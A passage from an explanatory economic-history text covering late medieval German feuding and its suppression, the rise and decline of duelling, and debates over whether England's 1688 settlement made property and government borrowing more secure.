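But if the feud would cost the lender 150, he would lose 40 by feuding, and the borrower may ignore him. Broman and Vanberg (2022) modeled feuding formally and found that it deters exploitation only within limits, because both weak and strong parties have trouble making credible commitments. In these models, arbitration helps even when the arbitrator has no soldiers, because his verdict provides information that makes the wronged party's threat more believable.

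Reputation could also make a feud worthwhile even if it lost money. *Reputation as a common source of cooperation and violent conflict* (2020), a later article by Zmora, treats feuds as costly signals by which a noble showed his qualities and his commitment to aristocratic values. In the example, a feud that loses 40 florins pays for itself if it prevents more than 40 florins' worth of broken promises later.

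Zmora analysed 278 feuds in Franconia, most of them between 1460 and 1520, and found that nobles' usual opponents were neighbours, relatives and their own feudal lords. According to Carroll (2012), in *Review of Hillay Zmora, 'The Feud in Early Modern Germany'*, Zmora concludes that feuds usually began over resources and rights, and that honour then kept them going. Because the parties depended on one another, they attacked property and tenants rather than each other. Feuders also tended to come from the wealthier families, contrary to the popular image of the impoverished robber baron.

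Carroll accepts much of this but rejects Zmora's further claim that feuding grew out of men's competition for wives. Saxon nobles wanted good marriages as much as Franconian ones did, yet Franconia was more violent. He also asks who compiled the files on these feuds, and why, since the compilers decided which quarrels counted.

In the loan example, the villagers who lose their cattle have neither borrowed nor lent anything. The historian Gadi Algazi made their position central to his attack on Brunner in the 1990s. He compared the lords' protection of their peasants to the Mafia's, because the lords as a group were the danger that peasants needed protection from. Each feud renewed that need, whether or not any lord intended it. Zmora reports that other historians found serious problems in this model, but Sharp has since taken up Algazi's argument with new evidence.

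### What the damage registers record

After a raid, the lord of the plundered villages often had his officials list the losses. Sharp used five such registers from the Regnitzland, a border district around the town of Hof, covering 1384 to 1402. They record attacks on about forty villages, 27 of which the raiders burned. The raiders took 589 cows, 520 sheep, 324 horses and more than 300 pigs, and they held 32 people or groups for ransom. The registers record 19 killings and mention others without giving a number. One peasant lost two axes, three cloaks, four dresses, a bed and two loaves of bread, and two others lost the shoes they were wearing.

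Sharp puts the total damage at about 41,000 florins, nearly two and a half times the annual income of the burgraves of Drachenfels, a wealthy noble family. He estimates that no more than about 500 men did it all. The money totals are less reliable than the lists of animals, because the lords who commissioned the registers had good reason to value their losses highly. The loss of animals was itself heavy, since a family without oxen or horses could not plough properly.

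Repeated raids could empty a district. In the Sintfeld, south of Paderborn, people permanently abandoned 40 of 41 settlements over about thirty years from 1370. In a contested area on the river Leine, more than 60 per cent of the arable land went out of use during the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. Plague had also reduced the rural population, so it is hard to say how much of the abandonment the feuds caused, though contemporaries in the Sintfeld blamed them.

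Sharp (2025), in *Seigneurial predation in the late medieval feud*, describes plunder and regular tribute as parts of one system by which lords lived off the countryside. In *The Late Medieval Feud as Entrepreneurial Endeavor*, he treats feuding as a business and calls Hans von Rechberg, a fifteenth-century noble, a great "feud entrepreneur". This is destructive entrepreneurship in Baumol's sense. Some lords made little effort to justify their plunder with a legal claim. In 1389 an official of the archbishop of Mainz set out to plunder wagons of wood, and two officials of a neighbouring prince ambushed him and took the wagons. The chronicler explains only that they wanted to be the strongest.

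Sharp also disputes that custom limited the violence. During a feud that lasted from 1336 to 1349, the bishop of Halberstadt personally set fire to a nunnery. His opponent, the count of Regenstein, broke into Halberstadt on Christmas Eve while the townspeople were in church, and killed many of them. One of the bishop's knights later killed the count and, finding no tree nearby, hanged the body from his lance. In 1378 the abbot of Fulda's men raped captured women in front of the walls of Hersfeld. The abbot replied that his men had done nothing wrong, citing a ruling by one of his own courts that awarded him the townspeople's lives and goods. In the 1440s a cavalry captain warned the town of Soest that his men would rape any women who went out to bring in the harvest, "as it is customary".

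These cases disprove the claim that feuders generally respected the limits, but we can't use them to estimate how often feuders broke them, because Sharp chose them to show violence that other historians had passed over. A prince, prince-bishop or prince-abbot fought in each one, and two were struggles over a town's independence, so the stakes were much higher than in a quarrel between knights over a toll. The cases also don't refute Volckart's argument, since the fear of feuds could make lords keep their promises to each other even while their feuds ruined the peasants. It is difficult to measure how much trade this fear made possible, because a threat that worked left no feud to record.

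### The Perpetual Peace

In the summer of 1495 King Maximilian I met the empire's princes, nobles and towns at Worms to discuss defence against the Ottoman Turks and peace at home. On 7 August he issued the Perpetual Peace. According to the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Reform (1495)*, nobody of any rank could make war on another person, declare a feud, rob, besiege or burn, or feed or shelter anyone who did. Anyone with a quarrel had to take it to court. Baumbach, in *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495*, notes that rulers had announced similar restrictions several times since 1467, but this was the first permanent ban. It overrode every existing privilege, so lords lost their right to wage war and received no compensation for it.

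The penalty was the imperial ban, a form of outlawry. Anyone could seize a banned person and his possessions without legal risk. His feudal lord took back his lands and did not have to return them while he lived. His allies' promises to help him became void. People nearby had to join the pursuit of a robber as if they had suffered the injury themselves. The law thus left most of the enforcement to the outlaw's neighbours and rivals, some of whom stood to profit from it. If the outlaw had a fortress, the chief judge was to ask the king and an annual assembly to send troops. The king also promised not to lift a ban until the injured party had received satisfaction and agreed.

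The new Imperial Chamber Court, which first sat in Frankfurt, was to decide the quarrels that had led to feuds. In the loan example, a lender who can recover his 110 florins through a lawsuit costing 20 has no reason to spend 60 on a feud, as long as somebody makes the borrower obey the judgment.

To pay for enforcement and for war against the Turks, the assembly agreed on the Common Penny, the empire's first direct tax. For four years, a person with property worth 500 florins was to pay half a florin a year, and a person with 1,000 florins was to pay one florin. Anyone richer was to add as much "as he sees fit". Poorer people aged 15 or over were to pay one twenty-fourth of a florin each. Someone with 10 florins therefore owed about 0.4 per cent of his property, four times the rate for a person with 1,000. Jews of every age had to pay a full florin each. Parish priests were to oversee the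 collection, and seven treasurers in Frankfurt were to guard the money.

The tax failed. The empire revived it several times, for the last time in 1544, and then returned to an older system in which each prince or town paid for a fixed number of soldiers. This left the taxing of subjects to the princes, who also controlled most of the troops, so an emperor who wanted to punish a peace-breaker needed their help.

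In 1555 the imperial assembly made the Imperial Circles, regional groups of territories dating from 1512, responsible for raising troops against peace-breakers and carrying out the Chamber Court's judgments. German History in Documents and Images estimates that the Court and the Circles took a generation or more to become secure.

### Why feuding went on, and what made it stop paying

Feuds between Franconian nobles and princes peaked in the early sixteenth century, after the 1495 ban. Carroll and Zmora attribute this to the princes' efforts to consolidate and extend their rule, which threatened the nobles' independence. A noble who had lost land or rights to a prince might reasonably doubt that a court would restore them. If he feuded, he could often find another prince to shelter him, or escape across a border.

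The princes of Saxony dealt with both problems. According to Sharp, they made themselves the usual mediators in local disputes; one surviving volume of their settlements in Thuringia covers thirty years and fills 297 leaves. A law of 1446 required their subjects to use only the territorial courts. The princes also stationed governors with armed men in each district, demanded yearly accounts from the governors, and kept files on feuders. Between 1491 and 1496 they signed agreements with the archbishop of Magdeburg and the king of Bohemia that let each side pursue suspects into the other's territory. When Thuringian knights complained about disorder in 1523, the princes answered that the peace-breakers feared these governors most.

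The princes had good reason to bear the cost because, like Olson's stationary bandit, they lost tax income whenever anyone plundered or burned their villages. Knights became more likely to be captured, and their alternatives to feuding improved. Princes could offer them posts, often as governors who hunted feuders, and people of all classes were taking their disputes to court in unprecedented numbers. Carroll credits this rise in litigation with ending the feud. The hostility continued, however, and moralists complained that lawsuits were themselves a sign of enmity.

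Nobles also restrained one another. Franconian knights formed associations partly to settle quarrels among their members. The Swabian League, an alliance of princes, nobles and towns in southern Germany, kept the peace among its members while feuding with outsiders. In 1523 its army destroyed 23 castles belonging to Franconian knights it accused of supporting a notorious feuder.

Zmora finds that noble feuding declined steeply after about 1520. Feuding declined more slowly elsewhere in society. Carroll points to many later feuds among commoners, and Sharp argues that feuding continued well into the seventeenth century. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a feud, because some of these later quarrels were never formally declared and aimed at revenge instead of a settlement.

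### The end of Wilhelm von Grumbach

Wilhelm von Grumbach was a Franconian knight who held land from the bishop of Würzburg. He quarrelled with Bishop Melchior von Zobel in the 1540s and later helped a neighbouring margrave plunder the region. After the margrave's defeat in 1553, the bishop seized Grumbach's estates. Grumbach went to the Chamber Court, as the law of 1495 required, and the court ordered the bishop to return the estates. The bishop kept them, and Grumbach had no way to enforce the order.

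In April 1558 some of Grumbach's men killed the bishop. Grumbach denied ordering it, but few believed him, and he fled to France. The following year he pleaded his case before the imperial assembly without success. In October 1563 he captured Würzburg with a force of horsemen, plundered the city, and made the cathedral chapter sign a treaty restoring his lands.

By the older standards, Grumbach's feud was successful, because a court had upheld his claim and violence had brought his opponents to a settlement. But the emperor refused to recognise the settlement and placed him under the imperial ban. Grumbach took refuge in Gotha with Duke John Frederick II of Saxony, who hoped Grumbach's schemes would win back the title of elector, which the duke's father had lost to a rival branch of the family. When the duke would not give Grumbach up, the emperor banned him too, and ordered the Elector Augustus,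 the head of the rival branch, to carry out the sentence. Augustus besieged Gotha during the winter of 1566–67. Grumbach had called on his fellow German knights to rise, but hardly any came, and the garrison mutinied in April. The victors tortured and quartered Grumbach, and the duke spent his remaining 28 years in captivity.

The ban worked here largely because Augustus had his own reasons to attack a rival who threatened his title. Enforcement was far from impartial, since nobody had raised an army to make the bishop obey the Chamber Court. But Grumbach's fate made the risk clear to other knights and to any prince who thought of sheltering them, and no comparable noble feud followed.

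### France and England

France had a stronger king but no equivalent of the settlement at Worms. Philip IV banned noble feuds outright in the early fourteenth century. After revolts in 1314 and 1315, his successors granted charters that recognised the custom of feuding in several regions, and later kings confirmed it elsewhere when they needed the nobles' support. Kaminsky found that nobles generally flouted the restrictions and that kings ignored or pardoned the violations. The royal archive contains nearly 54,000 pardons from 1302 to 1568, although these cover many kinds of crime. In 1439 Charles VII declared that only the crown could raise troops, and from 1445 he kept a standing army paid from regular taxes. The French crown therefore had the money and soldiers that the Common Penny later failed to provide for the German crown.

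English law never explicitly recognised a right to feud, but Kaminsky believes the English gentry and nobility feuded vigorously anyway and usually went unpunished. The legal status of feuding is therefore a poor guide to how common it was.

### How many noblemen died in battle

The best long-run figures come from family trees digitised by the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and private genealogists. They cover 115,650 European nobles who were born between 800 and 1800 and lived past the age of 20, and include an exact date of death for about 76,000 people. The records rarely include the cause of death, but a statistical test can identify days on which more nobles died than chance would explain. The ten deadliest days in the records are all dates of major battles. By this method, about 30 per cent of noblemen died in battle before 1550, and fewer than 5 per cent afterwards. The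 rate for women is far lower and shows no trend, as expected if the method detects battles.

The estimate for the earlier period may be too high, because the exact date of death is more likely to be recorded for a man who died in a famous battle than for one who died in bed. The method also misses most feuds. A knight killed in a skirmish with a neighbour would usually have been the only noble in the records to die that day, so the method does not count his death as violent. The figures therefore measure how often nobles died in large battles and are weak evidence about private war.

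The sharpest fall came between 1500 and 1600, when German nobles gave up feuding. But the family trees are heavily weighted towards England and Wales, where the Perpetual Peace did not apply, so the German law cannot be the main cause. Armies were also growing much larger and relying more on common foot soldiers with pikes and guns, so nobles made up a smaller share of the men at risk.

### Into the princes' armies

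The legislation of 1495 already offered nobles another use for their skills. The Perpetual Peace ordered the arrest of soldiers who roamed the country without a lord. Under the law on the Common Penny, if the empire hired troops, it was to give preference to princes, counts, barons and knights whom it considered more capable than others.

Götz von Berlichingen, the most famous of the feuding knights, took this route in his sixties. He had fought the city of Nuremberg and the bishop of Bamberg between 1512 and 1514, and spent years under the ban or in confinement. In the 1540s he served the emperor Charles V in campaigns against the Ottomans and then the French.

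Princes could now keep such men employed with tax revenue, and they used them against one another. The Thirty Years War, which began in 1618, killed perhaps a fifth of the empire's population, mostly through disease and hunger. Its armies supported themselves largely by demanding money from towns and villages and threatening to burn those that did not pay, as feuding lords had done.

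## How duelling ended

European nobles gave up feuding but kept a smaller kind of private fight, the duel of honour, in which two men fought with matched weapons under agreed rules. It spread from Italy to France, England and Germany in the sixteenth century and lasted among European elites until about 1900, although it was illegal for most of that time. Rulers repeatedly banned it and then forgave the offenders. *Dueling for Honor and Identity Economics* (Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei, 2013) cites a count of 6,000 royal pardons in France between 1600 and 1610. Under English law, killing a man in a duel was murder, but judges and juries seldom treated it that way. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while he was prime minister.

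A duellist won no property from his opponent, so his reward must have come from other people. Economists have suggested that the reward was the trust a man could earn by fighting, while historians have looked to changing ideas of how a gentleman should behave.

### The rules, and what refusal cost

Most duels began with an accusation of lying or cowardice. Kingston and Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, explain that even tugging a man's nose was a grave insult, because it meant exposing him as a liar. Each man appointed a friend, called his second, to negotiate. If the accuser would not withdraw or explain his words, the insulted man could challenge him. The challenged man then chose the weapons, time and place, and the two sides agreed on the distance and the number of shots.

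By the late eighteenth century, the seconds' main job was to prevent the fight or end it quickly. Prime Minister William Pitt fought the politician George Tierney in 1798. Each man fired twice, Pitt sending his second shot into the air, and the seconds declared honour satisfied. Some seconds secretly put too little powder in the pistols. *The taming of the duel* (Shoemaker, 2002) repeats a comic report of two hairdressers whose seconds loaded the pistols with half-boiled potatoes.

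A gentleman who refused a challenge from an equal could expect contempt. Army officers would speak to such a colleague only on duty. In 1814 a court martial dismissed a British officer for not issuing a challenge after a public insult. Civilians felt the pressure too. Shoemaker describes two attorneys, friends who quarrelled while drinking and then fought a duel despite efforts to reconcile them, apparently because each feared what people would say if he did not.

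### A test of who could be trusted

Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed proposed in *The Duel of Honor* (2006) that duelling helped elites decide whom to trust. Under patronage, ministers and great landowners filled public offices with people they knew. An official could embezzle or change sides with little risk of detection, so a patron wanted someone who would lose a great deal if elite society cast him out. How much he would lose depended on his friendships, family alliances and favours owed, which Allen and Reed call social capital and which outsiders could not easily observe. Duelling helped reveal it, because a man with little social capital would not risk his life to keep his place in that society.

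Suppose two men each value their lives at 1,000. By refusing a challenge, a well-connected man would lose offices and friendships worth 150 to him, while a pretender would lose only 30. If one duellist in fourteen dies, the expected loss from fighting is about 71, so the well-connected man fights and the pretender refuses. If one in five dies, the expected loss is 200 and both refuse, and if one in fifty dies, it is 20 and both fight. Duelling therefore distinguishes the two men only when the risk of death is neither too high nor too low.

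This account makes sense of several odd features of duelling. A trivial insult was enough to start a duel because the duel was a test of the two men, which both could pass. A gentleman had no reason to fight a labourer, who could not hold the offices at stake. Skill should have counted for little, since an expert swordsman who accepted a beginner's challenge would have revealed nothing about what he was willing to sacrifice. As a place in elite society became less valuable, duels would have had to become safer, or even well-connected men would have refused to fight. Duelling should have disappeared once governments appointed officials on merit.

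In 1996 the legal scholar Eric Posner wrote that duelling survived partly as a barrier to entry, because aristocrats could afford to train their sons to fight. That is plausible for swords, but London's duellists switched to pistols, which took much less training.

### Swords, pistols and deaths in London

*Learning from the Demise Of Duelling* (Corfield, 2019) reports that Shoemaker found accounts of 236 duels in the London area between 1660 and 1830, using newspapers, diaries, pamphlets and court records. They averaged fewer than 1.5 a year, and only 4.5 a year at their peak between 1776 and 1800. Many duels must have gone unrecorded, but the known ones involved very few people.

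More than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died, about a quarter were wounded, and only half escaped significant injury. After duellists changed to pistols in the later eighteenth century, the death rate fell to about a third of that, and more than two-thirds escaped unharmed. The true rates of death and injury were probably lower for both weapons, because harmless duels were less likely to leave a record. Part of the fall may also come from better reporting, since most of Shoemaker's cases date from later years, when more newspapers could report a duel in which nobody was hurt.

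The pistols don't explain the improvement, because gunsmiths were making them more accurate. One officer reckoned that even a poor marksman who could aim deliberately had a five to one chance of hitting his man. But etiquette forbade careful aim and rifled barrels, and practising beforehand was bad form. Duellists typically stood about ten paces apart. They increasingly fired together at a signal, such as a dropped handkerchief, so they had to look away from each other until the last moment. In 72 of 78 duels, they fired no more than two shots each.

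Sword duels had already become somewhat less deadly before this change. In the early eighteenth century, 5 of 18 participants died, compared with 4 of 22 later, though these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Under Charles II, the seconds had often fought alongside the principals. When the Duke of Buckingham and Lord Shrewsbury fought with two companions each, all six men were wounded and two died.

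Allen and Reed's theory fits these changes well. Pistols reduced the advantage of training, and the rules kept the risk real but moderate. As the theory predicts, the great majority of duellists were nobles, gentry and military men. Officers and soldiers alone made up about a third of duellists before the last quarter of the eighteenth century and a larger share afterwards. However, men had also fought with swords when the chance of death was one in five or worse. The theory can explain this only if a place in elite society was once worth considerably more.

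### Honour as a credit rating

Kingston and Wright agree that duelling was a rational way to earn trust, but they think duellists mainly needed to convince lenders. In their model, people meet at random and deal with one another repeatedly, and a man shows that he deals in good faith by making a sacrifice to defend his honour. Their best examples are planters in the American South, who had large estates but also large debts that creditors could call in at short notice.

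Suppose a planter has an estate worth 10,000 dollars and debts of 8,000. If someone calls him a liar and his creditors demand their money at once, he may have to sell quickly for 6,000. He then loses his 2,000, and the creditors lose another 2,000. If the risk of death is one in fourteen, a duel that prevents this is worth fighting if he values his life at less than 28,000 dollars. Kingston and Wright guess that only about half of duellists survived, and at that risk he would have to value his life at less than 4,000. Their explanation is more convincing, then, if duels were much safer than they supposed. The creditors also have little reason to discourage him from fighting. If he wins, his credit is intact, and if he dies, his executor can sell the estate slowly and pay them.

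Kingston and Wright predict that duelling will fade once banks can judge borrowers from accounts and credit histories. The pattern in the United States fits this prediction. Duelling declined in the North in the early nineteenth century, as formal lending developed, but became more common in the South. The South's weaker legal system may also explain the difference. In Bates College's *Those infamous 1800s pistol duels* (2024), the economist Paul Shea argues that Southerners lacked good legal remedies for slander and libel, and that duelling deterred attacks on people's reputations reasonably well.

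The credit theory is harder to apply to London. Debt was common among gentlemen there, but many recorded quarrels concerned speeches in Parliament, remarks in letters, or an officer's courage. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei also object that Kingston and Wright's model assumes no formal enforcement, whereas duelling flourished where courts and codes of honour coexisted.

### Manners and public opinion

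Shoemaker's own explanation is cultural. Eighteenth-century Londoners became less tolerant of violence, and writers on manners taught gentlemen to control their anger and consider other people's feelings. A sword fight rewarded aggression, but a pistol duel required a man to stand still under fire, which let him show courage without anger. Many people also came to see honour as a matter of conscience rather than reputation.

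There is good evidence that ordinary people disliked duelling. Servants, friends and passers-by often tried to stop fights. When two Americans duelled in Hyde Park, several men bathing in the nearby lake ran to intervene but arrived too late to prevent a death. Duellists moved from streets and taverns to remote heaths, and some wounded men lied to their families about what had happened.

This secrecy seems strange if duels were meant to protect reputations. Shoemaker concludes that duellists were performing for an ever smaller circle. A small circle would have been enough for Allen and Reed's explanation to hold, provided it included the people who controlled appointments.

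Changing manners are a better explanation for why duels became safer than for why duelling stopped. According to Shoemaker, the new restraint may have helped duelling survive by making it easier to tolerate. Duels were most frequent in the decades when London's debating societies were condemning them.

### England stopped, but France and Germany did not

The last fatal duel between Englishmen in England took place in 1845. The last recorded fatal duel of any kind in England was in 1852, when one French exile killed another in Surrey. *A Polite Exchange of Bullets* (Banks, 2010) suggests they may have fought over politics. Three of the seconds went to prison for two months.

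In France, duelling became a middle-class habit. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei report 598 recorded challenges in the 1880s, of which 431 led to a fight. Sixteen men died, just under 2 per cent of those who fought. Most duellists used a light sword and stopped at first blood. At least 363 of the quarrels involved journalists, but only two of those quarrels ended in death. The politician Georges Clemenceau may have fought as many as 22 duels, according to the magazine Historia.

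German duels were less common but much deadlier. About one in five ended in death, so roughly a tenth of the participants died. Most duellists fought with pistols at close range and often exchanged several shots. Officers set the standard, but officials, doctors, merchants and students could also take part. By one estimate, about 5 per cent of German men were eligible to duel.

These differences are a serious problem for the theory that appointment by merit ended duelling. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei ask why duelling lasted in France and Germany, which had professional bureaucracies by the late nineteenth century. In England, duelling ended some twenty years before appointment by merit became widespread. The government opened most of the civil service to competitive examination only in 1870, and army officers could buy their commissions until 1871.

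Allen and Reed's supporters could reply that British governments had been abolishing well-paid posts with few duties since the 1780s, so patronage was losing its value long before examinations replaced it. They could also point out that German regiments still voted on whom to admit as officers. German duels were dangerous enough to test a man's commitment, but French duels probably weren't, since even the pretender in the earlier example would fight at a 2 per cent risk. French duels look more like a fairly safe way for journalists and politicians to defend a public reputation.

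The credit theory has a similar problem, because France and Germany both had large modern banks by the 1880s. Vahabi and Hassani Mahmooei instead emphasise what duelling meant in each country. In their account, the English associated it with disorder, the French with individual liberty and equality, and the Germans with military rank. This describes the differences well but explains them less well, because much of the evidence for what duelling meant comes from who kept duelling.

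### Why the later rules worked better than the bans

A ban on duelling is unlikely to work while refusing to fight does a man more harm than the legal penalty for fighting. In London, a duellist who killed his opponent in a fair fight could expect a pardon or a token punishment, while a man who refused could lose his friends and his career. Harsher legal penalties changed little, because the people who had to impose them often accepted the code of honour themselves.

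In 1837, France's highest court began to apply the ordinary law of homicide to duels. Recorded duelling deaths fell from an average of 23.6 a year in 1827–34 to 5.6 in 1839–43. But juries acquitted the defendants in all 34 duels that came before them between 1837 and 1842, and people kept duelling, though they switched from pistols to swords or stood farther apart. A new duelling code, published in 1836, had already recommended stopping at first blood, so the court's change may not explain all of the fall in deaths.

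The British measures of the 1840s reduced what a man lost by refusing a duel. The army's revised Articles of War of 1844 approved of officers who apologised for an offence or accepted an apology, and threatened duellists with dismissal. Officers were the largest group of duellists, so this mattered more than a similar rule would have in any other profession. The government also refused pensions to the widows of officers killed in duels. An officer could now decline a challenge by saying he had to think of his wife, and his colleagues could no longer be sure he was a coward. Men quickly began using this excuse, which the historian Antony Simpson, quoted by Shoemaker, saw as a sign that many had privately disliked duelling all along.

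Changes in defamation law gave people another way to answer an insult. Under the Libel Act of 1843, a defendant in a criminal case could plead that his words were true and that publishing them benefited the public. If this defence failed, the verdict helped clear the name of the man he had accused. But the reform was limited. Truth was already a defence in civil cases, and a man could seldom sue over a spoken insult unless it had cost him money. Gentlemen had also already begun taking quarrels to court and to the newspapers in the eighteenth century. By 1890 a lawsuit was the normal response. When fellow guests at Tranby Croft, a country house, accused the army officer Sir William Gordon-Cumming of cheating at cards, he sued them for slander and lost.

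It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because they came within a few years of one another and duelling had already declined greatly by 1840. The army's rules probably mattered most at the end. In Germany, where the army still expected officers to duel, they continued to do so until the First World War. But army rules cannot explain the French case, because most duellists there in the 1880s were civilians.

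Kentucky tried to deter ambitious men from duelling by barring duellists from public office. Anyone taking office had to swear that he had not fought a duel, sent or accepted a challenge, or acted as a second. Atlas Obscura's *The Long Quest to Get Southerners to Stop Dueling* quotes the oath, which Kentucky's officials still take. If men duelled partly to qualify for office, the ban removed a reason to duel as well as adding a penalty. It did not end duelling across the South, where the practice declined decisively only after the Civil War.

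## England after 1688: limits on the ruler's power to take

The German princes could suppress feuds because they had become stronger than the feuding parties. A government that strong can also seize its subjects' property, and they have no higher court to appeal to. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that England largely solved this problem after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced King James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange.

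### How the Stuart kings raised money

The Stuarts, who came to the throne in 1603, regularly spent more than they collected. Parliament demanded limits on royal power in return for new taxes, so the kings looked for money elsewhere. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, then made the lenders renew the loan year after year. They waited until 1628 for repayment. Such loans were hard to refuse. In 1626 the crown sent leading refusers to prison or into service abroad.

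James also sold the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He then exceeded that number, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The crown sold monopolies over established trades such as soap and starch, which ruined other people's existing investments. In 1640 Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt.

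The courts gave limited protection, because the king paid the judges and could dismiss them. Two chief justices, Coke and Crew, lost their posts after ruling against the crown. The Star Chamber, a royal court, could also reverse some judgments that went against the king. Parliament abolished it in 1641, shortly before the Civil War. The restored monarchy defaulted again in 1672, when Charles II stopped payment on more than a million pounds of debt.

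### A lender who fears default

Suppose a king borrows 100 and promises to repay 110 in a year. If he defaults, nobody will lend to him again, and he loses the ability to borrow, which is worth 15 a year to him. If he discounts future income at 10 per cent a year, that ability is worth 150 to him today, so he gains by repaying. But if a war threatens his throne, he cares much less about later years. If he then discounts at 25 per cent, the ability to borrow is worth only 60 to him, and he does better to keep the 110.

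A lender who expects a war therefore refuses to lend, even if both sides would have gained from a loan that the king repaid. Asking for 130 instead of 110 gives the king even more to gain by defaulting. The lender can safely lend only an amount that leaves the king owing less than 60.

Now suppose the king depends on taxes that Parliament must renew, and Parliament would withhold taxes worth 80 to him if he defaulted. Default now costs him 140, so he repays even in wartime, and the lender can safely lend the 100. Economists call the king's promise a credible commitment, meaning that he will still have good reason to keep it when repayment is due. The restriction makes the king better off because it lets him borrow.

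North and Weingast accept that a ruler's concern for his reputation, like Olson's encompassing interest, often gives him enough reason to behave well. They argue that institutional restraints are necessary mainly during wars and other emergencies.

### Taxes, judges and the Bank of England

After 1688 Parliament firmly controlled new taxes and gained the right to audit how the crown spent the money. The king could no longer dismiss a judge for an unwelcome ruling. For each new long-term loan, Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to one of these loans became the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the crown without Parliament's consent. The government would endanger its access to further credit if it stopped paying the Bank.

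North and Weingast give several reasons why Parliament generally did not use its new power to plunder people itself. Only the crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and independent courts could protect property against either. The merchants and landowners in Parliament also had their own wealth to protect. The king accepted the bargain because it gave him enough money to fight France, and because Parliament had now removed two kings.

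North and Weingast's main evidence is the growth of government borrowing.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | No such loans |
| 1695 | £6.2 million | £8.4 million | 8% and 14% (1694) |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1740 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million | 3% (1739) |

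Government debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national product to about 40 per cent in nine years, mostly to pay for the war with France. Interest rates fell, although a greater need for money would normally push them up, so North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to trust the government. They also saw the growth of banks and trading in private securities as a sign that property in general had become safer, though they admitted that the data were too sparse for a thorough test.

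### Was property insecure before 1688?

Gregory Clark tested the wider claim in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996) by studying the return on land. If a field brings in £5 a year and buyers want a 5 per cent return, they will pay £100 for it. If they fear a 2 per cent chance each year that the king will seize it, they will want a return of about 7 per cent and pay only about £71. If the Revolution had made land safer, the return should have fallen after 1688. Clark found that it stayed stable through the Civil War, the Revolution and the first half of the eighteenth century.

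Clark relied on property held by charities. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that a greedy king would probably have looked for easier victims. Bottomley (2023), in *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*, adds that an earlier study of private land sales did find prices rising relative to income between 1650 and 1814. Charities also escaped the payments the crown demanded when land passed to an heir.

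The harshest of these was wardship. If a landowner who held land by military tenure died leaving a child as heir, the crown could take custody of the child and part of the estate, and usually sold the custody to a courtier or another favourite. The buyer could also arrange the child's marriage. Bottomley found that land subject to wardship sold for 10 per cent less than exempt land, which shows that royal exactions did reduce property values. But Parliament abolished wardship in 1646, and the restored monarchy confirmed the abolition in 1660, so this improvement cannot be credited to the Revolution.

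Cox largely accepts that ordinary property was already secure. In his view, the Stuarts mainly attacked Parliament's rights, because they wanted to rule without it. He therefore expects the effects of 1688 to appear where investors depended directly on political permission, such as in building toll roads or making rivers navigable. Before the Revolution, a king could sell such rights himself and later grant competing ones. Investors completed about as much road and river work between 1695 and 1709 as between 1604 and 1688. The share of bills that passed in Parliament also rose, from 30 per cent or less before the Revolution to 59 per cent in 1701–15. Some of the extra investment may simply reflect that Parliament met more often, but its regular meetings were themselves a result of the settlement.

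### Did lenders trust the new government?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, challenged the evidence on borrowing. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of war and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions in international markets explain some of the later fall. Britain also borrowed at rates no lower than those paid by European countries whose rulers faced weaker limits. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

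London's earlier history supports their doubts. According to *Financial Developments in London*, London's interest rates had come close to Amsterdam's by 1680, when they briefly reached 4 per cent. This happened as the city government issued more debt and investors traded it more easily. The gap between the two cities' rates widened again after 1688 and lasted until the 1730s.

Cox replies that the amount lenders offer is a better measure of trust than the interest rate. As in the example, a lender who distrusts a king does better to limit the loan than to charge more. The English crown had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but it had £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715. The interest rate on this debt started at about 13.5 per cent and fell to 8.5 per cent by 1699, much as one would expect when lenders are getting to know a new borrower.

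War increased the crown's need to borrow, so the growth in debt does not reflect lenders' trust alone. But even in peacetime, in 1699–1700, Parliament authorised new loans equal to about 46 per cent of the crown's yearly income, compared with about 5 per cent under James II. The default of 1672 is stronger evidence that Parliament's backing mattered. Charles II stopped paying debts he had contracted on his own authority but did not repudiate those that Parliament had authorised. The default also shows that this backing had some value before the Revolution.

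### Ministers, parties and creditors

Cox also disagrees with North and Weingast about which reforms mattered. They stressed Parliament's power to block a default. Cox points out that if the tax set aside for a loan brought in too little, either the king or Parliament could cause a partial default by refusing to approve a new tax. He thinks Parliament's power to block new loans and two other changes were more important.

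The first limit was on how long taxes lasted. Charles II and James II had received the customs revenue for life, but Parliament at first gave it to William for only six months at a time. Cox calculated the share of the crown's income that Parliament could threaten to end, giving less weight to taxes that had longer to run. The share was about 7 per cent for James and 69 per cent for William and Mary.

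The second was ministerial responsibility. The king could act only on the advice of ministers, and Parliament could threaten to withhold money to force out a minister whose advice it disliked. Earlier Parliaments had only drastic remedies, such as cutting off funds in the middle of a war or overthrowing the king. Dismissing a minister was much less drastic, so the threat was easier to believe. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700.

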